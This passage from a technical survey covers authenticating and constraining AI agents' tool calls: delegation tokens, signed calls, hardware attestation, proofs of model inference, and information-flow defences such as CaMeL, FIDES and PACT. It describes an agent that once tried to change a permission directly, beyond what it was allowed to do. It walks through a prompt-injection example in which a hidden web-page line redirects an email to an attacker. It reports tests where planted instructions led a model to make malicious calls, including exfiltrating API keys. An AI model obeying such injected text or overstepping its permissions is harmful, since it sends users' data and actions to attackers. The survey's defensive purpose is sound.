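The user can also authorize an agent directly by signing a delegation token. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), this token refers to two others, one identifying the user and one identifying the agent, and specifies an expiry time or an address for checking whether the user has revoked it. A service can then verify who authorized which agent, but the user's signature does not cover the agent's individual calls.

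Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, have the caller sign every call. Every agent and tool has its own key, and the caller computes

*s* = Sign(*K*, arguments ‖ policy),

where *K* is now the caller's key, "policy" identifies the rules for the call and ‖ joins the two. Before the tool runs, an enforcement point on the receiving side verifies the signature, retrieves the policy and checks the arguments against it. A proxy can no longer change the recipient unnoticed.

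A policy *P* = (*R*, *D*, *C*) consists of allowed resources, denied resources and constraints such as numeric limits. Two policies combine as

*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *D*₁ ∪ *D*₂, strictest of *C*₁ and *C*₂).

Adding a policy can only narrow what a caller may do. Delegation follows the same rule, so a sub-agent receives only the permissions that it already has and that the delegating agent grants. The system also carries the user's identity through the chain of calls, so a log can record "Alice via Claude accessed file". With a shared key, the log would identify only the service.

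Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system caught every violation in 174 test cases with no false alarms. These tests measure how well it enforces its existing policies. If the policy lets the agent write to any address, the agent will sign an injected recipient and the call will pass. A missing policy imposes no constraints. The guarantees also hold only if the key registry and policy store are trustworthy and no application can bypass the enforcement points.

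*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TOKENPROV, which links signed calls into a history that starts from the user's authorisation. Its purpose is to check bills from model providers, which charge by the token, a unit of text. The user signs a policy, for example allowing at most two calls to a certain model. The runtime signs a record of each call it starts, and each record contains the hash of whatever preceded it. When the runtime passes a call to a broker, which chooses a provider, the broker countersigns, and the provider countersigns when it accepts the call. Each party keeps a copy, which it can give directly to an auditor to expose a call missing from the bill.

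Du and colleagues compared TOKENPROV with simpler logs. The attacker could produce valid signatures for the runtime and broker, and in some tests also for the provider. A log of individually signed records accepted the first false bill in all 100 trials. TOKENPROV rejected all 1,600 attempts, but so did a signed log that also checked the countersigned handoffs and matched calls to charges. Those checks seem to account for most of the protection in these tests. TOKENPROV added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to a request of eight model calls.

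The scheme fails when services collude. The auditor accepted the history in all 500 trials when the runtime and broker hid a call together, and did so again when all three services agreed on a false history. TOKENPROV covers only calls to models, not calls to tools. In the running example, an equivalent scheme would require the mail server to countersign each request to send an email.

### A valid token and an unwanted call

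An ordinary OAuth token would not stop the injected email. The token is valid for the right mail server, its scope allows sending, and the runtime can prove that it holds the key. These checks establish that the agent was entitled to send mail, but they don't establish that the user wanted this email.

Unwanted calls can arise without an attacker. In Biometric Update's article about Emily, an engineer recalls a test agent whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent tried to change the permission directly.

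Governments face the same gap. In November 2026, Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reported an assessment by Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank. She rated existing infrastructure as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action through a national ID system, and as partly able to establish whom an agent acts for. She described the means to confirm that a specific action falls within the agent's authority as still "to be built".

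More detailed grants narrow the gap. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request permission for one action on one resource, such as viewing a single dashboard, and a service can make that permission valid for a single use. But someone still has to translate "email the summary to Ana" into the right permissions, and Kasselman and colleagues leave that step outside their framework. They also warn that a click on the agent's own confirmation screen is not authorisation. The authorisation server has to issue a grant that reflects the user's choice, because otherwise the mail server's only evidence of that choice is the agent's claim.

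Payment protocols go further by having the user sign the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, calls these signed statements mandates. If the user is present, the merchant signs a cart listing the items and price, and the user approves it by signing on a trusted device. A merchant who later raises the price won't have the user's signature on the new amount. If the user will be absent, they sign an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a type of product and a maximum price.

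A signed cart is good evidence that the user approved that purchase, provided the device displayed it accurately. An intent mandate for "running shoes under $120" leaves the choice to the agent, so a manipulated product page could still steer the agent to a poor pair at $119. Signatures also don't determine who bears the loss. At a conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026), the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations.

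### Revocation, long chains and shared accounts

A server that verifies signed tokens on its own will accept a token until it expires, even if the user has withdrawn permission and expects the agent to stop at once. The server can instead check each token with the authorisation server, but this requires an extra request. Kasselman and colleagues recommend combining short-lived credentials with revocation notices that servers can subscribe to, so that they can discard cached decisions when permission is withdrawn.

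Delegation makes it harder to withdraw permission. Suppose the user withdraws it at 16:10, when the agent's token has five minutes left and the sub-agent's separate token runs until 17:00. Unless the authorisation server has linked the two tokens, the sub-agent can keep sending email for another 50 minutes. Macaroons make this easier, because the mail server can reject the identifier *n*, which cancels every token derived from it. The Kantara Initiative's risk framework, as Biometric Update describes it, includes the similar problem of identities that outlive their agents, as well as agents whose abilities grow while their authorisation stays the same.

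Existing standards also handle long delegation chains poorly. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that OAuth was not designed for agents that delegate to other agents, and that OAuth 2.1 does not change the delegation rules. According to *AI Identity*, no widely deployed token format carries an explicit delegation chain that a service can verify cryptographically. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Control the Chain, Secure the System* adds that permissions should narrow at each handoff but often do not.

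Even without a delegation chain, a service may be unable to tell two agents apart. If a user's email agent and scheduling agent run in the same application, their tokens may name the same user and the same software. MCP's preferred way to identify a client is now a web address that describes its software, which does not by itself distinguish one running copy from another. Separate credentials for each agent would solve this but would weaken the user's privacy. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) warns that stable identifiers could let services link a person's activities across a job search, a medical condition and a house move. A service may need proof that an agent has authority without needing to know who granted it.

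### IETF and NIST work on agent identity

The IETF is mostly adapting existing standards. Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, combine OAuth with systems that already give short-lived identities to cloud software. In their draft, they require each agent to have exactly one such identifier and describe static API keys as unsuitable. The IETF's working group on workload identity adopted the draft and by September 2026 had replaced it with its own version, which remains a working document. Participants at the IETF's San Francisco meeting that autumn also held an exploratory session on tracing delegation between agents.

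The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on agent identity in February 2026 and received more than 600 responses. In October it published ten principles in Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal access that others can revoke. An agent's permissions should also remain separate from its decisions about what to attempt. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, and it plans demonstrations for both companies and consumers. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, has warned against consent exhaustion, in which people face so many approval requests that they stop considering them.

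## Proving which model and software produced a call

A signature on a tool call shows only which key signed it. A correctly signed request to write to Ana Ruiz shows the mail server that the sender holds the agent's key, but the sender could be running a different model from the one the owner chose, a modified runtime or no model at all. The owner may know little more, since many agents use a model hosted by an outside provider. Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* points out that a provider who charges by the token can profit by quietly substituting a cheaper model, such as one with 7 billion parameters in place of one with 70 billion. Evidence of what ran can come from the provider, the hardware or the computation itself.

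### Edited histories and signed reasoning

A model keeps no record of earlier requests, so with many services the runtime resends the whole conversation after each tool call, including the model's own earlier output. Whoever controls the runtime can rewrite that history. They could insert a turn in which the model looked up Ana's address and received the attacker's address instead, and the model could not reliably detect that the lookup never happened.

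Anthropic makes some of these edits detectable. Before a tool call, Claude may produce a thinking block, which records its reasoning and includes a signature field. Anthropic describes this field as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning; the readable text is only a summary. On recent models, the block is also valid only with the system prompt, tool definitions and messages that preceded it. In Albert's (2025) tutorial *Extended thinking with tool use*, since updated for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the service rejected a request with an altered signature and another in which the only change was "Thanks!" added to the end of the user's earlier message.

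The check leaves much about a tool call unproven. The service accepts a history from which the client has removed the thinking blocks, and in Albert's third test it dropped the mismatched block and accepted the edited message. The tool call also comes after the thinking block, so the block's signature and its tie to earlier messages don't cover the call. A later thinking block would cover it, but the call has usually run by then. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but older accounts have to opt in on Sonnet 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the check is meant to prevent distillation, the training of another model on Claude's output.

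Google attaches similar signatures to Gemini's function calls, mainly to carry the model's reasoning from one step to the next. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, Gemini 3 rejects a request if a required signature is missing, but it checks only the current turn. When the model makes several calls at once, only the first has a signature, so if an agent emails Ana and a second colleague in parallel, the second call is unsigned. Google also documents two placeholder values that switch off validation so that developers can insert calls the model did not generate.

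Both schemes let the provider recognise its own output when a client returns it. The mail server can't use either scheme, because it can't check the signatures and usually never receives them. A runtime could send the mail server a call with the attacker's address and return the model's original call to the provider.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares four vendors' offerings, using their May 2026 documentation. Anthropic and Google provided signed reasoning or calls. OpenAI's strict mode enforced a call's structure but didn't sign it, and Amazon Bedrock kept audit logs but didn't sign individual calls. Ansari rates the mechanism as currently deployable, but only in a form that the provider itself can check; a second rater placed it one step lower. None of the four vendors offered a certificate that would let an outsider verify that a particular model had produced a particular output.

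### Remote attestation, step by step

A trusted execution environment is a region of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. Remote attestation lets a distant party check what is running inside. Suppose the agent's runtime is in such an environment and the mail server wants proof before it accepts any calls:

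1. **Measure the code.** As the environment starts, it hashes each component before running it and adds the result to a chain, *m*ᵢ = *H*(*m*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *H*(*c*ᵢ)), where *c*ᵢ is the *i*-th component. The final value *m*, called the measurement, changes if anyone alters, adds or reorders a component.
2. **Create a key.** The software inside generates a new key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
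3. **Sign in hardware.** The mail server sends a random number *n*. The processor then signs a report, *R* = Sign(*K*, *m* ‖ *n* ‖ *H*(*pk*)), where *pk* is the new public key and *K* is a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
4. **Verify.** The mail server checks that the certificate leads back to the manufacturer, that *n* is the number it sent, that *m* matches an approved release of the runtime, and that *H*(*pk*) matches the public key it received.
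5. **Accept calls.** From then on, the mail server accepts calls signed with the matching private key.

The random number prevents an attacker from presenting a report made before someone replaced the software. The hash of the public key prevents an attacker from presenting a genuine report from another machine and then signing calls with their own key.

The mail server also needs a list of approved measurements, which can come from the publisher or from build provenance. The list must be current, or the server will reject new releases and accept old ones with known flaws. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the strength of the evidence depends on the hardware's design and on trust in the manufacturer's attestation service.

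A measurement taken at launch can't show what happens to the software afterwards. If an intruder exploits a flaw to take control of the approved runtime while it is running, they can sign calls with the attested key.

The measurement covers the model only if the weights are among the measured components. When the runtime calls a provider's model over the network, attestation of the runtime shows which program sent the context and received the reply, but not which model generated the reply. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) partly addresses this with a proof that the agent's program ran unmodified and that each reply came from the named model service. The provider could still have used a different model behind that service.

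### Attested agents and tool servers

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, built Omega, a system that attests the model as well. It runs many agents in a single protected virtual machine on an AMD processor, connected to an NVIDIA H100 GPU with its own memory protection. Before the user sends a request, Omega returns a report that covers the processor and the GPU. After the run, a second report covers the agent's code, the model, the policies, the user's input and the result.

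Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega can reuse most of these measurements, so a repeated request mainly takes the roughly 0.2 seconds needed to attest its input and output. Excluding measurement time, each step of an agent's work took 36% longer on average than in ordinary, unprotected containers. The prototype lacked the hardware separation between agents that the design calls for, though Bodea and colleagues estimate that this separation would add less than 0.1%.

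They also used Tamarin, a tool that checks security protocols automatically, to prove that if a user successfully verifies the final report, a genuine Omega system computed that result for that request, and an attacker who controls the network learned neither the request nor the result. The proof assumes that the processor and GPU attestation work correctly.

Attestation itself doesn't have to be slow. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.18 seconds to attest the processor and GPU together. This includes a further layer that attests individual applications, which takes only 1.3% of the time.

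Attestation can instead cover the tool server, which helps when the tool runs on someone else's machine. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) issues a short-lived permission, called a lease, for a remote tool and checks it immediately before the call runs. In tests with 190 attacks, the version without attestation let 30 through, all involving a compromised, substituted or mismatched tool server. With every check in place, 95% of normal requests finished within 15.3 milliseconds, compared with 12.2 milliseconds for OAuth alone. The integration with real components does not yet include production hardware attestation, so these times probably understate the delay.

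Bodea and colleagues list attestation as a defence against tool poisoning, but, like a pinned hash, it does not protect users if the approved version was already malicious.

Ansari found no commercial model service that exposed attested inference through its main interface. Google offered the underlying protected machines but did not extend attestation to Gemini calls. Ansari attributes the delay to product decisions, since the hardware is already available, and expects that vendors could comply with a requirement within two to three years.

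### Physical attacks on the hardware

All of this depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), made public in October 2025, reports extracting such keys from fully updated Intel servers by observing traffic between the processor and its memory. The equipment cost under $1,000, while earlier work had put a comparable setup at about $170,000. With an extracted key, an attacker can sign a valid report for unprotected software. Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation by presenting a report from a different computer. On AMD processors, they recovered a signing key from inside a protected virtual machine, and an agent's call-signing key could be exposed in the same way. Two related attacks on older memory, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared only weeks before TEE.fail (The Hacker News, 2025).

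The attacks require physical access, which Intel and AMD don't promise to protect against. Bodea and colleagues exclude it too. Attestation is therefore still useful against a remote intruder or a compromised operating system, but much less useful against an operator who owns the machine and wants to cheat. This is a serious limitation for the mail server, which may have no information about the operator except the report. Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't fix the memory encryption in current chips. Some deployments have instead begun to verify that a machine is in a secure data centre, or to accept only listed processors, so the mail server also has to trust whoever controls access to the building.

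Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) report that the security claims for NVIDIA's GPU design are hard for outsiders to verify because it contains proprietary components and undocumented functions.

### Proofs of the model's computation

A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to trust hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment *C* to the model's weights *w*, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each output *y*, it supplies a proof that it knows weights *w* such that

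*C* = commit(*w*) and *y* = *f*(*w*, *x*),

where *x* is the input and *f* is the model's computation. The provider can't feasibly produce a valid proof for an output from different weights.

Checking a computation can take far less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication. To check a claimed product *AB* = *D* for large *n*-by-*n* matrices, the verifier can pick a random vector *r* and test whether *A*(*Br*) = *Dr*. This takes about *n*² steps, while computing *AB* the usual way takes about *n*³. A wrong *D* is unlikely to pass several such tests. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of this idea that also hide the weights and cover the model's other operations.

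The proof is slow to produce. An early system described in *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) needed 88.3 seconds for an image classifier with 15 million parameters. zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved an inference by a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes this as thousands of times slower than running the model. An agent that makes twenty calls in a task could not wait for such a proof before each one, although an auditor could ask for proofs afterwards.

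A proof of one inference also leaves out the rest of the agent's run. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) covers the full path from input text to chosen output, along with the tool results that the model read. For each result, it adds a smaller proof that the result came from a particular web server over an encrypted connection or from a particular program. In the running example, this would stop a provider from inventing the web page's contents.

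zkAgent is fast because it proves a whole transcript in one pass instead of producing a separate proof for each token. This works because in a Transformer, the usual architecture for language models, each token's computation depends only on the tokens before it, so a single pass over the complete transcript reproduces every step. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, proving a 512-token transcript took 0.40 seconds per token, or about three and a half minutes in total, 767 times faster than the previous best system. Verification took 0.42 seconds. For a run of a real coding assistant, the proof took 99.74 seconds to produce and 0.28 seconds to verify.

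These methods are still improving quickly. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) and *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) present further systems for proving language-model inference. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a method that lets a client use Llama 2-70B on someone else's machine with 179 megabytes of local storage, compared with the 140 gigabytes needed to run the model locally. Arbitrum Foundation reports that researchers at Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum, cut proof generation from about 15 minutes to milliseconds. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes succinct proofs as currently best suited to an agent's local tools and smaller models, and Ansari found no vendor that offers them.

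### Fingerprints and repeated runs

If the verifier also has the weights, it can repeat some of the work and compare the results. An exact comparison would often fail because different GPUs add numbers in different orders and round differently. TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues introduced in 2025, tolerates these small differences. While the model runs, the provider records the largest of its intermediate activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and encodes them as a polynomial, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and checks that its activations are close enough to the recorded ones. This is faster than generating the text, for the same reason that zkAgent can prove a whole transcript in one pass.

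Matching activations show that the claimed model processed the text, but not necessarily that it generated the text. A dishonest provider could write a tool call by other means, run it through the claimed model and submit the resulting fingerprint. The verifier therefore also needs to check that the model was likely to generate those tokens.

An auditor can reduce the cost by repeating only a random sample of calls. If a provider cheats on a fraction *p* of them and the auditor checks *k*, the chance of catching at least one is about

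1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Auditing a random sample of calls protects the owner from being overcharged much better than it protects against a single harmful action. If a provider substitutes a cheaper model in *p* = 1% of calls, an audit of *k* = 300 calls has about a 95% chance of including at least one substitution. But if an intruder forges one payment among 10,000 calls, the same audit has only a 3% chance of checking it.

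Repeating a call also requires the recorded input and access to the same model. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) notes that this needs the provider's cooperation. Its scheme accepts a run if the original and repeated outputs are similar enough, and adds a zero-knowledge proof so that the auditor doesn't have to read either one. The proof establishes only that similarity, so someone still has to ensure that the repeated output came from the model. A similarity threshold is also risky for tool calls, because an email address that differs by one letter may belong to a different person.

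| Method | Reported cost | Hardware | What a successful check establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation in Omega | 8.3 s for the platform, 15.6 s for the model and 1.6 s for the agent, mostly reusable; about 0.2 s for input and output | Special processor and GPU where the agent runs | Genuine hardware ran the approved software and model, provided nobody extracted its keys |
| zkLLM | Under 15 minutes for an inference by a 13-billion-parameter model | GPU for the prover | The committed model performed this inference correctly |
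| zkAgent | 0.40 s per token for GPT-2; 99.74 s to prove and 0.28 s to verify a coding-assistant run | No trusted hardware | The committed model produced the whole run, using tool results from the stated sources |
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus one pass through the model to verify | GPU and model weights for the verifier | The claimed model processed this text |
| Repeating a sample | One further run for each sampled call | Access to the same model and the recorded inputs | Frequent cheating is unlikely |

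### Correct computation and correct content

Even a perfect proof would not stop the injected email, because neither a proof nor attestation checks whether a call matches what the user wanted. The input *x* includes the web page with its hidden line, and the output *y* is a call to the email tool with the attacker's address. If the model follows the hidden line, *y* = *f*(*w*, *x*) is true and the proof verifies. Attestation also succeeds, since the approved model and runtime did exactly what their code specifies.

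The same applies to mistakes that involve no attacker. Basu points out that a model can run correctly and pass verification while confidently stating something false, and proposes signed receipts for tool calls as a way to check an agent's factual claims with less computation.

Bodea and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the context of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, such as to buy a second guitar or to send the contents of a file of API keys to an outside address. Without a policy check, the model made the malicious call in about 98% of cases. Attestation would not have revealed the problem, because it would have correctly identified the model and software in every case.

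A policy check outside the model then blocked all the malicious calls. The researchers had written each policy for the attack it would face, so the result doesn't show how well the policies would handle an unexpected attack. When an attack raised the amount of a bank transfer, the policy asked the user to confirm, so it worked only if the user noticed the wrong amount. Blocking the harmful calls also didn't fully restore the agent's usefulness: the agent made the correct tool call for 99% of requests in normal use, 71.2% with the malicious text and 81% once the policy was added. Attestation can still show an outsider that the policy check was part of the software that ran.

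*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tries to directly attest the behaviour of agents on supercomputers. Its system, AEGIS, reports whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job. For the mail server, a signed statement that the agent has written only to permitted recipients would be more useful than a hash of its code. But someone has to derive the right constraints from the job, and an agent can satisfy them and still make a poor choice.

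Proofs of computation narrow an investigation. If zkAgent's proof covers the run that sent the email, an investigator can rule out a substituted model and a fabricated web page, and can confirm that the hidden line was in the context when the model wrote the recipient's address. The proof doesn't show whether that line caused the model to choose that address, and the model's stated reasoning may not reveal the cause either.

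## Tracing where each argument came from

A runtime can distinguish an address the user supplied from one the model read on a web page if it records the origin of each value and checks that record before the value reaches a tool. Proof that the approved model produced the call does not show where the address came from.

### Labels and the rules for combining them

The theory behind such records dates from 1976, when Dorothy Denning published *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. In information-flow control, every value carries a label, fixed rules give the label of any value computed from others, and the system checks labels wherever a value could do harm. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents with two kinds of label. An integrity label is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who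 may read the value. Writing ⊔ for the combination of two labels,

T ⊔ U = U

{user, Ana} ⊔ {user, Ben} = {user, Ana} ∩ {user, Ben} = {user}

A summary that draws on a trusted request and an untrusted page is untrusted. If the agent combines a note that Ana may read with one that Ben may read, only the user may read the result. The labels form a lattice, so any two have a single least restrictive label that covers both. Combining labels can only keep or tighten them, so a value doesn't become more trusted by passing through more steps.

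Tracing is harder with language models. In an ordinary program the system can follow each value through each operation, but inside a model any token may affect any later one. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that the markers on a value are lost once it enters the model's context. To be safe, the system has to assume that everything a model writes has the combined label of everything it has read. A strict check is then as coarse as the rule on privileges that David C relays, and would block even the correct email to Ana Ruiz.

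### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, avoids the problem by keeping untrusted content away from the model that plans. It builds on a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, with one model for planning and another for reading. For the email to Ana, it works as follows:

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that fetches the page, summarises it and emails the summary to Ana.
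2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the fetched page in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. The interpreter passes the page to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels the summary with its sources and permitted readers. Before it sends the email, it runs a policy, a small function that receives the call with its labelled arguments and allows or denies it.

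The hidden line on the page can spoil the summary, but it cannot add a call or change the recipient, because the program already fixes both. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. The page can still determine which branch of the program runs. If the program also emails Ben whenever the page mentions a deadline, the page's author can decide whether Ben gets that email.

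Labels are essential when the plan itself takes an argument from untrusted content. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that looks up Bob's email address in a chat channel and then sends him a message. The plan is correct, but anyone who can post in the channel could supply the address. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents, shows in a similar case that an address extracted from an untrusted email keeps its untrusted label, so a policy can block the call.

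CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the call, so an agent may finish a long analysis before its last step is blocked. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, turns the program into a finite-state model and checks it before any tool runs. One of its rules forbids deriving a payment's recipient or amount from untrusted data. If the program fails the check, the privileged model receives the offending path and tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT approximates loops, so it may reject some safe programs, and checks that depend on actual values must still wait until the program runs.

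### FIDES: hiding values from the planner

Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, lets the planning model decide one step at a time. The runtime keeps a label for the conversation so far. When a tool result would make that label more restrictive, the runtime stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then request an email to Ana with the variable holding the summary as the message body, and the runtime inserts the text just before the call.

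The recipient and the decision to send are both trusted (T), because the model's context contained nothing untrusted when it chose them. The body is untrusted (U). A policy can require T for the recipient and the decision while accepting U for the body. A separate confidentiality policy allows the email only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

Some tasks require the planner to use information from untrusted content. Suppose the user wants a calendar event created if any of three emails contains a meeting request. FIDES uses a quarantined model to answer yes or no and shows the planner only that answer. An attacker may be able to change the answer but can't fit an instruction into it. The answer's label also records its type, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email and still reject free text from the same source.

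FIDES controls explicit flows, in which data moves into an argument, but an observer can still infer something about secret data from the order in which the agent calls its tools. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee that would prevent such inferences, but found it would essentially forbid any publicly visible call after the agent had read something secret.

### The cost in completed tasks

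Most measurements of these defences use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 97 user tasks in a simulated office, Slack workspace, bank and travel agency. It pairs these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases, with the malicious text placed in data that the agent's tools return. Ordinary code checks the final state to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded. An injection could fool a model used as the judge as well as the agent, though such a judge might be more flexible.

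*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a full run of CaMeL in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when no attack was present. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the output format to every tool description to get reasonable results. On a benchmark where a team of agents shares industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the reduction was 13.4 points, so better planning seems to recover part of the loss.

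FIDES also stopped every attack in Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, after they corrected for cases that AgentDojo had misjudged. When FIDES hid values but enforced no policies, 21 attacks still succeeded because the model could ask to see what a variable contained. With policies, FIDES completed an average of about 50% of tasks across the four environments, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent and 42% for an agent that applied the same policies without hiding anything. Costa and colleagues labeled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels relied on knowledge that developers would not have about future attacks.

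The extra model calls also cost money. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for a design based on CaMeL and 29.6 times for one based on FIDES, which sends the full history back to the planner at every step.

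Better models will not recover all the lost tasks. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, and the account number appears only in that file. A rule against taking the recipient from an untrusted file blocks the payment, and relaxing the rule would also let a forged bill through. The user has, perhaps unintentionally, let the file's contents determine the recipient, and tracing the account number to that file can't establish whether it is genuine.

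AgentDojo's attacks also succeed much less often against newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the benchmark for teams of agents and found that, without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. They warn that the last result does not show immunity, since attacks that adapt to their target have exposed weaknesses in every frontier model tested. A perfect AgentDojo score is therefore weak evidence that a defence works when it runs on a recent model, and the argument from the defence's design matters more.

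### PACT: a requirement for each argument

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, start from the observation that untrusted text becomes dangerous when it determines an authority-bearing argument, which is one that decides where power is directed or what is done. Their system, PACT, lets the model read the page and checks each argument of the resulting call against a contract for the tool. The contract assigns every argument one of six roles:

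- **Target:** a destination such as a recipient, web address or file path. It must come from the user or a more trusted source.
- **Command:** code or a query to execute. It needs at least the user's authority, and for some tools more.
- **Credential:** a password or key, which only a trusted constant may supply.
- **Content:** text that the call carries, such as an email's body. External data is acceptable here.
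- **Selector:** a filter or identifier that picks out an object. The requirement depends on the tool.
- **Control:** a setting that changes the tool's behaviour, such as whether to overwrite a file. The default is conservative.

Sources have a fixed order of trust, TRUSTED > USER > TOOL_OUTPUT > EXTERNAL. TRUSTED covers constants from the runtime, TOOL_OUTPUT covers structured results from internal tools, and EXTERNAL covers web pages, emails and other material that an attacker could write. Each value *v* has a provenance tag

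π(*v*) = ⟨*O*, *τ*, *B*⟩,

where *O* is the set of sources that contributed to the value, *τ* is its level of trust and *B* is the set of obligations, which are conditions someone still has to meet before the value can be used. When the agent combines two values, the new tag is

⟨*O*₁ ∪ *O*₂, min(*τ*₁, *τ*₂), *B*₁ ∪ *B*₂⟩.

Combining values therefore keeps every source and every open obligation, and the result is only as trusted as its least trusted part.

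PACT checks three conditions for each argument immediately before a call executes. The value's trust must reach the minimum for that argument, none of the value's sources may be on the argument's forbidden list, and all obligations attached to the value or required by the contract must have been met. If any argument fails, PACT blocks the call.

Suppose the contract for the email to Ana requires a recipient with USER trust that doesn't come from a web page, but allows the body to be EXTERNAL. The user's request contains Ana's address. The summary combines the user's instruction with the page, so its tag is ⟨{user, page}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩.

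| Argument | Requirement | User's recipient | Recipient from the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient (target) | At least USER; page forbidden | ⟨{user}, USER, ∅⟩ passes | ⟨{page}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩ fails |
| Body (content) | At least EXTERNAL | ⟨{user, page}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩ passes | ⟨{user, page}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩ passes |
| Result | | Email sent | Email blocked |

PACT can block the address in the hidden line without detecting that the line is an attack, and it would also block an address that the page's author had published in good faith.

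The list of sources catches cases that the trust level alone would miss. If an internal tool reformats text from a web page, the tool's contract may give the result TOOL_OUTPUT trust, which is enough for some arguments. The page remains in *O*, so the system will still reject the text for any argument whose sources must not include web pages. When Fan and colleagues stopped tracking sources across steps, security in a controlled test fell from 100% to 80%.

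These rules can also be too strict. If the user gives only Ana's name and the agent finds her address in the contacts list, the address has TOOL_OUTPUT trust and fails the check. PACT allows exceptions through certificates. A trusted procedure, such as one that asks the user to confirm the address, can raise the value's trust up to a stated limit for a particular role. The certificate keeps the original sources on record and does not apply to other roles.

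### Why a single verdict on the whole call fails

Suppose a monitor combines the tags of all the arguments and then makes one decision about the call. For the email to the user's recipient, it obtains

⟨{user}, USER, ∅⟩ merged with ⟨{user, page}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩ = ⟨{user, page}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩.

For the email to the attacker, it obtains

⟨{page}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩ merged with ⟨{user, page}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩ = ⟨{user, page}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩.

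The two results are identical, so the monitor must allow both emails or block both. Fan and colleagues prove more generally that some environments contain harmless and harmful calls that no monitor of this type can separate, but that a contract for each argument separates perfectly.

FIDES can already require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message, and CaMeL's policies can check the label on each argument, so PACT goes too far in describing both as systems that judge whole calls. PACT's contribution is a general set of roles that software can assign from a tool's schema, so nobody has to write a separate policy for every tool.

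### PACT's results and the accuracy of its labels

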